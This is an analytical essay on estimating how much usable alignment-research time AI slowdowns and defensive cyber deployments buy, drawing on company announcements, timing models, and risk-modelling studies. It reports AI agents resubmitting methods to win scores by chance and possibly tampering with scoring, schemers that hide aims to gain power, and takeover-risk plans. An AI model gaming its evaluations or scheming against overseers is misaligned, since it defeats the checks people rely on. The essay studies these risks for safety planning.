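According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that by withholding Mythos, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That was a lead in products on the market, and losing it does not delay a dangerous model. Anthropic still had Mythos and could use it internally during the four months without a general release, so that period is little help in estimating how much time is available for oversight.

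An apparent slowdown can be brief. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", although no formal agreement existed. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and GPT-6 Astra began rolling out two days later.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies agreed at the White House on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and covers how companies check themselves, not how fast they develop AI, so it leaves open whether competitors will use up the time that defensive deployments buy.

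On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive and that no security incident had prompted it. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

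Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the stock listing prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something.

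Evaluators working inside the company could check more. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI quickly promised to match it, which is some evidence that companies copy each other's precautions. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

The best outside measurement points to acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR published this only weeks before Amodei's announcement, so the estimate shows how fast Anthropic was moving when it decided to slow down, but not what the delay achieved.

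A delay can set AI progress back by much less time than it lasts. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges that continuing small-scale research will recover some of the six weeks, though by no means all. Lifland's estimate of a net setback of two or three days implies that over 90% of the time is recovered, but Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the setback.

The 14-day rule looks small as well. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to braking from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near a cliff. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Lifland's median estimates for three measures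 are:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | not given separately |

All the estimates for the waits are uncertain, and they assume that developers keep to the waits throughout the takeoff. Amodei wants US law to impose the 60- to 90-day wait on every frontier company and to let an agency lengthen it. Lifland's figures generously assume that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Even then, five months is less than half the shorter delay Amodei hoped for in September.

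## What extra time is worth for alignment research

*Usable research time* is the part of the time bought that people actually spend on alignment work, adjusted for how productive that work is:

usable research time = months kept × share of effort spent on alignment × productivity of that effort.

Months kept are the months left after competitors have used up their share. A productivity of 1 means the progress alignment researchers would make in a month without help from AI. In the example at the start, four of twelve months were left and half the effort went to alignment, which gave two months of work at a productivity of 1. If AI made the researchers 2.7 times as productive, the same four months would give the equivalent of 5.4 months of work without AI.

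The formula is only approximate. Doubling the share of effort probably doesn't double progress, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

### Why calendar months mislead

Suppose that AI can't speed up 30% of alignment work but does the rest ten times as fast. A job that used to take ten months now takes 3.7, three for the slow part and 0.7 for the fast part. The overall speed-up is about 2.7, so three months do the work of about eight. If *f* is the share that AI can't speed up and *k* is the speed-up for everything else, the general formula is

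speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Making the AI faster soon adds little. If it did its part a hundred times as fast, the overall speed-up would rise to only about 3.3, close to the most any AI could achieve. Reducing the slow part from 30% to 10% would do more, raising the speed-up to 5.3 even with the original AI.

The slow part includes the fixed time experiments take to run and the time people need to understand the results. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan by the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for an AI company near the frontier. They expect human understanding to become the main limit. A company that doesn't yet trust its AI has to hold back the AI's research until people can confirm it is correct, so a smarter AI might not produce more usable research.

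AI also speeds up the development of dangerous models. If developers would need 24 months to build a dangerous model without AI's help, and AI makes them five times as fast, they finish in 4.8 months. If AI makes alignment researchers only 2.7 times as fast, they do the equivalent of 13 months of unaided research in that time, instead of 24. A delay of about four months would let them do the other 11 months' worth.

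An average speed-up can hide a step that takes longer than the time available. A six-month safety test won't finish during a three-month delay, however fast the rest of the work goes.

### What automated researchers have done

The productivity of AI on alignment work is starting to become measurable. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported on AI agents that tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of other models:

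| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that its other answers show it knows to be false |
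| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write the code. A second AI checked the code for cheating, such as using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

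Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

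The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. For deception, the agents' method did only 20% better than the best human one. Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with 20% for humans, which is the average of six human proposals.

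An agent costs about $4 an hour, so a full 48-hour run by five agents costs around $960, not counting the chips they use for training. Eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results, so a lack of human direction didn't limit them on these problems. The 48 hours don't include the time people spent choosing and checking the benchmarks beforehand.

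In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for plans in which each model aligns its successor, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for the same kind of audit that measured its success.

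### Why harder problems may go more slowly

Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which matters for estimates of productivity. The agents could make 150 attempts because each took about half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each attempt took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts.

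Agents also have no score to improve if nobody has built a benchmark, which is likely for new or very rare failures. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore progress more slowly than capability, where it is easier to tell whether something worked. They didn't test whether the agents' improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Agents that cheat could inflate the measured productivity. The monitor flagged 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to score higher by chance, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the scoring itself.

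Some of the most important questions, such as whether a plan for aligning a superintelligence would work, have no score to tamper with. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Extra months of such research would make developers more confident without making their models safer, so an estimator should count only work that people have good reason to trust.

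### Early months and late months

If AI help keeps improving, a month shortly before the first dangerous model could be worth several months today. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued this in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). By then there should be more alignment researchers, who will understand the problem better and know what kind of system they have to align. Larsen and colleagues also thought a year of research with AI assistants might be worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022. Some of that gain has already arrived, because researchers now have such assistants.

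The more valuable late time is relative to early time, the more early time it makes sense to give up for it. If a late year is worth two early ones, losing a year now to gain six months later breaks even. If it is worth five to ten, gaining about five to ten weeks is enough to break even.

*Slowing AI* calls the period shortly before developers deploy critical models "crunch time" and broadly agrees that it is more valuable than the time before it. Developers can then apply costly safety methods to the critical models themselves. But more people will be competing to influence what happens, and the world may be changing much faster. Many of the advantages also depend on people realising they are in crunch time, because a company that thinks the danger is years away will not use its last months any better than earlier ones.

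Training new researchers and passing laws can take years, so a few extra months at the end won't make up for starting late. Slowing dangerous AI early doesn't always compete with slowing it later, though, because a law that slows it now makes a similar law later more likely.

Late months are also more dangerous, since stronger models are already in the world. Suppose a month's pause adds 0.2 percentage points of risk if it comes early and 2 points if it comes late, and that a month of late research is worth three months of early research. The early pause then yields the equivalent of five early months of research per point of added risk, and the late one yields 1.5. If hardening cut the late risk to 0.5 points a month, the late pause would yield six. Defensive deployment can therefore reduce the risk of each month of late research even when it doesn't delay the dangerous model.

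### Buying time instead of doing research

Larsen and colleagues concluded that 40% to 60% of alignment researchers should work on buying time, compared with the roughly 20% who did. Postponing dangerous AI by a year gives the whole field another year. They thought the best researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher could do more good by buying time for them than by doing research.

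Linch, a commenter on the same post, replied that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to advance AI. On those numbers, buying time looked about 100 times less efficient than research, so switching would make sense only for someone far better at buying time.

One calculation can combine both arguments. If 300 equally good researchers work on alignment, each does 1/300 of the field's work, so delaying dangerous AI by 1/300 of a year, or about 29 hours, is worth a year of one person's research. But if 30,000 people contribute equally to AI progress, a delay that long requires cancelling out a year's work by 100 of them. Researchers aren't equally valuable, which weakens Linch's objection but doesn't remove it. If 30 of the 300 are each worth 50 median researchers, a median researcher does only 1/1,770 of the field's work, and matching a year of it requires cancelling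 out a year's work by about 17 people.

That might be possible for someone who persuades a large company to change its plans, but not for most people. Larsen thought the strongest argument against buying time was that slowing the careful developers could let a less careful one win.

Linch's numbers matter more for extending the oversight clock than for patching software, because patching doesn't require anyone to slow those 30,000 people down. Headcount has also become a poorer measure of effort now that an agent costs $4 an hour, so the share of computing power spent on alignment may be more informative than the share of staff.

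### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers, from the point of view of people alive today, how long it is worth waiting for safety research. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

In the model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. A successful launch holds their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching now increases life expectancy when

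(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This comparison only covers launching now or never.

Waiting can be worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk, but about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. In the simplest version of the model, when the risk of failure is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it would cut that risk by at least 1.9 percentage points.

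In the model, launching early is best when safety research reduces risk either very quickly or very slowly. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait is about six months if research halves the risk every month, and about two and a half years if it halves the risk every year. If halving the risk takes a decade, it is best to launch immediately, because the deaths during the wait outweigh the small gain in safety.

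Bostrom then lets the rate of progress change. Before a launchable system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, he assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. Progress then returns to its earlier pace for several years before slowing sharply. Bostrom sums up the resulting policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many scenarios, it is best to pause for months or a few years once the system is ready. It can even make sense to speed up beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

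In another version, safety tests determine the launch date. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass does little to distinguish them. Repeated failures do reveal a very dangerous system, which the developer then keeps working on, but the expected delay is still usually short.

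The main objection is that this approach counts only people who are already alive. Suppose that only humanity's survival mattered, and that dangers other than AI had a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. With a 20% risk from AI, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by 0.08 percentage points, instead of 1.9. Bostrom leaves this wider perspective to later work. He also notes that, among living people, the old and sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

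The short pause also depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. Chen and colleagues' results make such a burst plausible for failures that benchmarks can measure, but offer little evidence about harder problems.

Bostrom warns that the model isn't a policy recommendation, because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly run pause could do harm. Pausing too early could make people less willing to pause again, drive the work into secret or military projects, or let better chips and algorithms accumulate until progress resumes all at once.

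### Handing the work to AI early

A company with a short lead may have far more safety work than it can finish. Suppose the work would take human researchers 25 years and the company has three months. It would have to do the work 100 times faster, which is impossible if people have to do more than 1% of it, however fast the AI is. Careful checking alone would probably take more than 1%.

In a handoff, people let AI make nearly all the research and strategic decisions without checking each one. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends that a company in a great hurry hand off early, to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. Redwood, which develops methods for AI control, expects weaker AIs to be easier to check and less likely to be *schemers*, systems that hide their real aims to gain power. AIs no smarter than top human experts might still work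 more than 30 times as fast as people. Weaker AIs also arrive sooner, which leaves the company more of its lead for testing them.

After the handoff, the AIs need some lead time to keep their successors aligned. If the handoff starts well, Redwood Research guesses that about a month of lead time would give the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. This guess assumes that the first AIs aren't schemers, which leaves out much of the difficulty.

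In Greenblatt and Larsen's plan, a company with a lead of one to 12 months keeps improving its AI until it is just capable enough for the handoff. The company then pauses and spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy. Pausing at this point gives the company more help from AI than pausing earlier, but a company that can't control its AI up to that point may have to stop sooner. The plan is for a company with too little time, and *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome".

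The objection to an early handoff is that it gives up the main protection against having misjudged the AI. If the AI is a schemer, people may no longer be able to stop it. Even an honest AI could make the kinds of errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and nobody would be checking closely enough to notice. A handoff that fails in the first month also wastes the remaining months, in which a rival might have had a setback or governments might have agreed to stop.

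Redwood Research also sees huge risks in a rushed handoff and would much rather have more time. With 12 months instead of three, people in the example could do up to 4% of the work instead of 1%. That is still very little checking, so a few extra months would make the handoff safer but wouldn't remove the need for it.

### Risk estimates for different leads

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of AI takeover under plans with different amounts of time for safety work. Plan A, with about ten years and strong international cooperation, has an estimated risk of 7%. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. Plan E, with the least political will and little or no lead, has an estimated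 risk of 75%. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a hypothetical delay about as long as Plan A's, in which American and Chinese action postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

These are one researcher's judgements, and the plans differ in more than time. Governments that cooperate for ten years would probably also spend more on safety and enforce better precautions. Dividing the 68-point difference between Plans A and E by 120 months gives about 0.6 percentage points a month, but this counts the benefits of cooperation as benefits of time and treats every month as equally useful. If Bostrom is right about the burst of safety progress, the first few months with a launchable system would lower the risk far more than the same number of months several years into the pause.

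## Putting the pieces into one estimate

The method below has seven steps for estimating how much usable research time a defensive deployment adds. In the example, a developer gives defenders a strong model six months before attackers get one as good. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to show the method.

1. **Name the event and the clock.** The event is an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out a country for weeks. Safe time ends when the chance of it passes 1% a month. This is an attack clock. The oversight clock has ten months left, so any delay beyond month 10 doesn't count.
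2. **Set the no-deployment case.** Suppose the developer would otherwise have withheld the model from everyone for the same six months, so the deployment gets credit only for hardening. Without it, the chance of the event would reach 1% a month in month 6.
3. **Estimate the head start.** Here it lasts six months. It ends when attackers can use a comparable model for this kind of attack, which may be before any open-weight model is good enough.
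4. **Estimate the share of exploitable risk removed before the head start ends.** If defenders fix 10% of the relevant flaws each month, they have fixed 60% by month 6. If 80% of systems have the fixes by then, the hazard falls by 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%.
5. **Convert that share into delay.** The hazard is 52% of what it would have been. With a doubling time of four months, it takes 4 × log₂(1/0.52), or about 3.8 months, to grow back. The chance therefore reaches 1% a month in month 9.8, just before the oversight clock runs out.
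6. **Subtract what adaptation and competitors take.** If attackers recover a quarter of the cut by switching to other routes, the hazard falls by only 36% and the delay is 2.6 months. If faster AI development then uses up half of that, 1.3 months remain.
7. **Convert the rest into usable research time.** If 30% of the effort goes to alignment and AI doubles the researchers' productivity, the result is 1.3 × 0.3 × 2, or about 0.8 months of unaided alignment work.

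The next table repeats the steps for defenders who fix only 2% of the flaws each month, or 12% by month 6. That is close to the share of Anthropic's reported open-source flaws that had a known patch in November.

| Result after each step | 60% of flaws fixed | 12% of flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in hazard | 48% | 9.6% |
| Delay | 3.8 months | 0.6 months |
| Cut left after attackers adapt | 36% | 7.2% |
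| Delay after attackers adapt | 2.6 months | 0.4 months |
| Delay left after competitors take half | 1.3 months | 0.2 months |
| Usable research time | 24 days | 4 days |

The 3.8 months is exact only because the example limits the monthly hazard. If it instead limited total risk to 10%, with a starting hazard of 2% a month, an immediate 48% cut in the hazard would add 2.1 months of safe time.

The length of the head start matters because it determines how many flaws defenders can fix. If attackers caught up after three months, defenders would have fixed 30% of the flaws, and the delay in step 5 would be 1.6 months before counting later fixes.

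The estimate must subtract adaptation from the cut in hazard rather than from the months of delay, because attackers who adapt restore some of the hazard. The difference is small for a 48% cut. But a 99% cut would delay the event by 26.6 months, and if attackers reversed a quarter of that cut, only 7.8 months of delay would remain.

### Why fixing 60% of the flaws may not remove 60% of the risk

Step 4 treats every flaw as equally dangerous, which is almost certainly wrong. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and ten of them account for 70% of the risk. One team fixes 60 of the other 90 and removes 20% of the risk. Another fixes those ten and 50 others and removes 87%. If 80% of systems install the fixes, the delay before adaptation is 1.0 month for the first team and 6.8 months for the second, even though both fixed 60% of the flaws.

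Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, gives a reason to expect results closer to the first team's. Organisations tend to start with the flaws that are cheap to fix. The expensive ones are often valuable to attackers and often lie in a system's basic design. For instance, one service may trust another that it shouldn't, and everything built on that mistake inherits it. Sistany concedes that there are exceptions, such as a memory error in a program that reads files from strangers, which is usually cheap to fix even though attackers will pay a lot for it.

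A team that knows what attackers use can do much better. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) gives an example in which patching the high-severity flaws found in criminals' ready-made exploit kits cuts risk by 60%. Patching the remaining flaws with a published demonstration exploit then cuts it by another 10%, and patching the rest cuts it by 3%.

A fix also removes risk only if an attacker would have found the flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) studied how often people independently rediscovered flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox. Rediscovery was less common in stable releases than in development versions, which suggests developers catch many easy flaws before release. A fix to released software may therefore prevent fewer attacks than an earlier one.

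Finding flaws without fixing them can make the time bought negative. Sistany argues that a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is more useful to an attacker than the program's source code, because the attacker no longer has to search for them. In the 12% case, 88% of the flaws are still on that list. If attackers stole the list and the hazard rose by 20%, the increase would outweigh the 9.6% cut, and the programme would lose about half a month of safe time.

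### Inputs that move together

Multiplying 60% by 80% is correct only if whether a flaw gets fixed is unrelated to whether the affected systems get updated. Suppose half the risk lies in well-run software, where developers fix 90% of the flaws and 95% of systems get updated. The other half lies in neglected software, where the figures are 30% and 65%. The averages are still 60% and 80%, but the hazard falls by 52.5% and the delay is 4.3 months. If the two update rates were swapped, the hazard would fall by 43.5% and the delay would be 3.3 months.

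The same problem affects uncertainty about the future. A developer that takes the danger seriously will probably lose less of the gained time to competition and spend more of what remains on alignment. Suppose the share of time left after competition and the share of that time spent on alignment are each equally likely to be 25% or 75%. If the two shares are independent, their product averages 25%. If they always match, the product is either 6% or 56%, and averages 31%.

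Other correlations between the inputs make the result more predictable. Fast AI progress could shorten the hazard's doubling time but also make alignment researchers more productive. A two-month doubling time with tripled productivity gives the same research time as a six-month doubling time with no productivity gain. Treating the two inputs as independent would add combinations that give three times as much research time, or a third as much, and these may rarely occur.

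Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, keep some of these links between inputs by taking all the inputs for each simulated outcome from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about one input may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing experts' answers would hide that.

A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which events depend on which, can represent such links directly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using one to decide when AI makes cyber risk unacceptable, and works through the case of AI-assisted phishing. But someone has to supply all the conditional probabilities, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. They also note that some simpler cyber risk models treat their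 inputs as independent or only weakly related.

### Replacing the points with ranges

In a Monte Carlo run, a computer picks a random value for each input from its range and calculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The table below gives a range for each input in the example. The range for updates loosely follows Abbasi's patching data. The second input combines adaptation with the unequal danger of flaws, so it can exceed 100% if defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first. The last two columns show the research time with one input at each end of its range and the others at their midpoints. With every input at its midpoint, the research time is 13 days.

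| Input | Range | Result at low end | Result at high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws fixed | 12% to 60% | 4 days | 24 days |
| Actual cut in hazard, as a share of the calculated cut | 25% to 125% | 4 days | 24 days |
| Share of effort spent on alignment | 10% to 50% | 4 days | 21 days |
| Doubling time of the hazard | 2 to 6 months | 6 days | 19 days |
| Share of the delay kept from competitors | 25% to 75% | 6 days | 19 days |
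| Productivity of alignment work | 1 to 3 | 6 days | 19 days |
| Share of systems updated | 70% to 90% | 11 days | 15 days |

If every value in a range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, the median result is about nine days, and 90% of results fall between about two days and six weeks. The median is below 13 days because multiplying several uncertain numbers gives many small results and a few large ones. (The run ignores the limit set by the oversight clock, which matters in only about one draw in 25.)

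The first two inputs together account for about half of the spread in the result, measured as the variance of its logarithm. Both concern how much risk the fixes remove, so better data on that would narrow the estimate more than better data on the doubling time.

That ranking depends on the chosen ranges. The result is roughly a product, so the input with the largest ratio of high end to low end has the most influence. Updates look unimportant only because their range is narrow. If the low end for updates were 26%, as in Verizon's data on known-exploited flaws, the result at that end would drop to 4 days, and updates would matter about as much as fixes.

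Published models disagree about the most important input for a similar reason. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) multiplies the share of systems still unpatched by the share of exploits that attackers have finished to get the exploitable share, which peaks at 41% after 55 days. Eliminating the time it takes to write patches would barely change this, because installing them takes much longer. In Landolt and colleagues' release game, writing and testing patches have the most influence, but that comparison covers only the five steps that AI speeds up, which don't include installation.

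Some inputs may be impossible to observe. In Faghani's simulation of connected systems, one number sets how much a backlog of unfixed flaws helps an attacker spread from one system to the next. Most organisations can't measure this number, so Faghani varied it from 0.05 to 2. As it increased, risk rose steeply and then levelled off. An organisation that knows it is on the level part of the curve doesn't need a precise value, but on the steep part a rough guess could leave it badly wrong about its risk.

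### What published risk models can supply

There is no agreed way to model these risks. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that the EU's code of practice for advanced AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods without defining them. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have calculated the chance of a serious accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and estimating the chance of each. This works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose AI.

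Researchers therefore rely heavily on expert elicitation, in which specialists estimate quantities that nobody has measured. Many use a version of the *Delphi method*, where experts answer separately, see each other's answers and revise their own. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this in a two-hour online workshop. They told experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of creating and deploying malware without AI, showed them benchmark hacking tasks of increasing difficulty, and asked how the chance would change if an AI could solve each one. The experts put it at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

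These answers raise a problem for any estimate that assumes steady doubling. A 25% chance can double only twice before it reaches 100%. If the other steps of an attack were as close to their limits, the hazard could keep doubling only through more attackers, more attempts or attacks on new kinds of target.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues model nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one type, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model make the estimates while playing five different experts.

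Where both panels answered, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of numbers and damage were up to 70% lower. Its estimate of the total increase in risk could be less than a tenth of the human panel's. The humans also disagreed most with each other on numbers and damage, and continued growth in the hazard would have to come from those inputs.

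This tests agreement, not accuracy. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all their experts could be far from the true value, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites better evidence from forecasts of events whose outcomes are now known, where language models come close to the accuracy of human crowds. But nobody can yet score a forecast of how much a future model will help attackers.

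The Murray and colleagues model also leaves out defenders' response to AI, so it can't supply the cut in hazard that an estimate of time bought needs. The estimate needs the chance of one named catastrophe too, but the model measures expected economic damage per year. Murray and colleagues say that rare, extreme attacks need separate treatment.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes a risk model built for Mythos Preview. It estimates the extra AI-enabled attempts as a fraction of the usual number of attacks, then multiplies by their chance of success and the harm each success causes. It assumes that Mythos Preview gives little help to state-level operations, which need rare access and long-term stealth. Those operations may be the most likely way to cause a national blackout, so the assumption could leave out much of the hazard in the worked example. The paper also warns that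 the volume of attacks may come to depend on AI capability instead of the number of attackers.

Survey totals are hard to convert into hazard rates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, put the five-year likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, even with pragmatic mitigations. It gives a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. A 10% chance over five years could mean a constant hazard of about 0.18% a month, or a hazard that starts at about one in 1.8 million a month and doubles every four months. The survey result is consistent with both, but hardening would buy far more time in the first case.

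Estimators can often say more about how much time a defensive deployment buys than about how much safe time is left, because the time bought depends on the size of the cut in the hazard and how fast the hazard grows. Suppose one panel's estimate of the hazard is ten times another's, and both expect it to double every four months. They will disagree by about 13 months on when it will reach 1% a month, but both will estimate that a 48% cut buys 3.8 months, provided the hazard starts below the cap, defenders finish in time and no other clock runs out first.

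### The objection from false precision

A critic could object to putting numbers on any of this. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so "3.8 months" comes from taking the logarithm of a guess, though it looks like a known quantity. The range of two days to six weeks covers only uncertainty about the inputs. The calculation also relies on the hazard doubling steadily and the seven steps leaving nothing out. If those assumptions are wrong, the true value could easily lie outside the range.

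The usual reply is that plans already assume a number. A developer that gives defenders six months expects them to achieve enough in that time to justify the wait. Anthropic chose to wait 14 days before using a new model for research, rather than two days or 200. Writing the assumptions down lets other people challenge them. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that publishing their estimates lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

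This reply justifies stating the assumptions, but it doesn't make the answer reliable. A published number can also mislead in ways a vague plan would not. Murray and colleagues worry that experts who review a finished model will drift towards its values. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can change what they predict and that forecasters who share friends and incentives may all make the same mistake. A widely quoted estimate that hardening had added a year of safe time could persuade developers to speed up, which would use up some of that year.

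Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI to structure scenarios, not as targets to optimise around. One way to do this for time bought is to run the calculation backwards. If a plan needs one month of usable research time and the other inputs match the worked example, defenders would have to fix about 73% of the flaws. If the plan needs two months, no fix rate is high enough, because fixing every flaw would give only about 1.6 months, which the oversight clock would cut to 1.2.

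These figures are useful even if they are only roughly right. On these assumptions, a planner who needs two months of research has more to gain from examining the share of effort that goes to alignment, or the oversight clock, than from debating patching. That conclusion would change only if the other inputs were substantially wrong, and the planner can check how wrong they would have to be.

### Observations that would narrow the range

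The most useful data would be fix rates weighted by exploitability. Evaluators could measure the effect of fixes with the patched-versus-unpatched test described earlier. Software companies could also report what share of their known flaws they fixed before each release. Sistany would count only confirmed flaws, remove duplicates and list partial protections separately. Each company would also have to say how it searched, or it could raise its score by looking for fewer flaws.

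Few companies have a reason to publish this. According to Sistany, no rule requires software vendors to report a flaw they know about until someone has exploited it or caused harm. Buyers therefore can't tell a product with no serious flaws from one whose vendor knows of many.

Estimating the head start requires dated evidence of which models attackers use. For each incident, investigators could record the model, the date the attacker began using it and the task it performed. GreyNoise's account of the PaperCut break-ins contains much of this, but one campaign can't show when most attackers gained a capability. A larger set of cases could show whether the head start for a given task lasted three months or six. In the worked example, that difference changes the estimated delay by more than two months. These records would still miss undetected attackers, who may well have the best tools.

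For the last step, developers could publish how much computing power they spend on alignment during a pause, compared with the month before. If the true share turned out to be between 25% and 35%, the range for that row of the table would narrow from 4–21 days to 11–15 days. Developers would have to say what they count as alignment, since work on security or on making a product more polite could otherwise inflate the figure.

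Estimators can also test themselves on questions that will soon have answers, such as how many of today's reported flaws will have a patch in three months. A poor record would be a good reason to distrust their estimates of time bought. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who forecast short, well-defined questions accurately may still do badly on long, vague ones, so a good record would be weaker evidence that the estimates are reliable.
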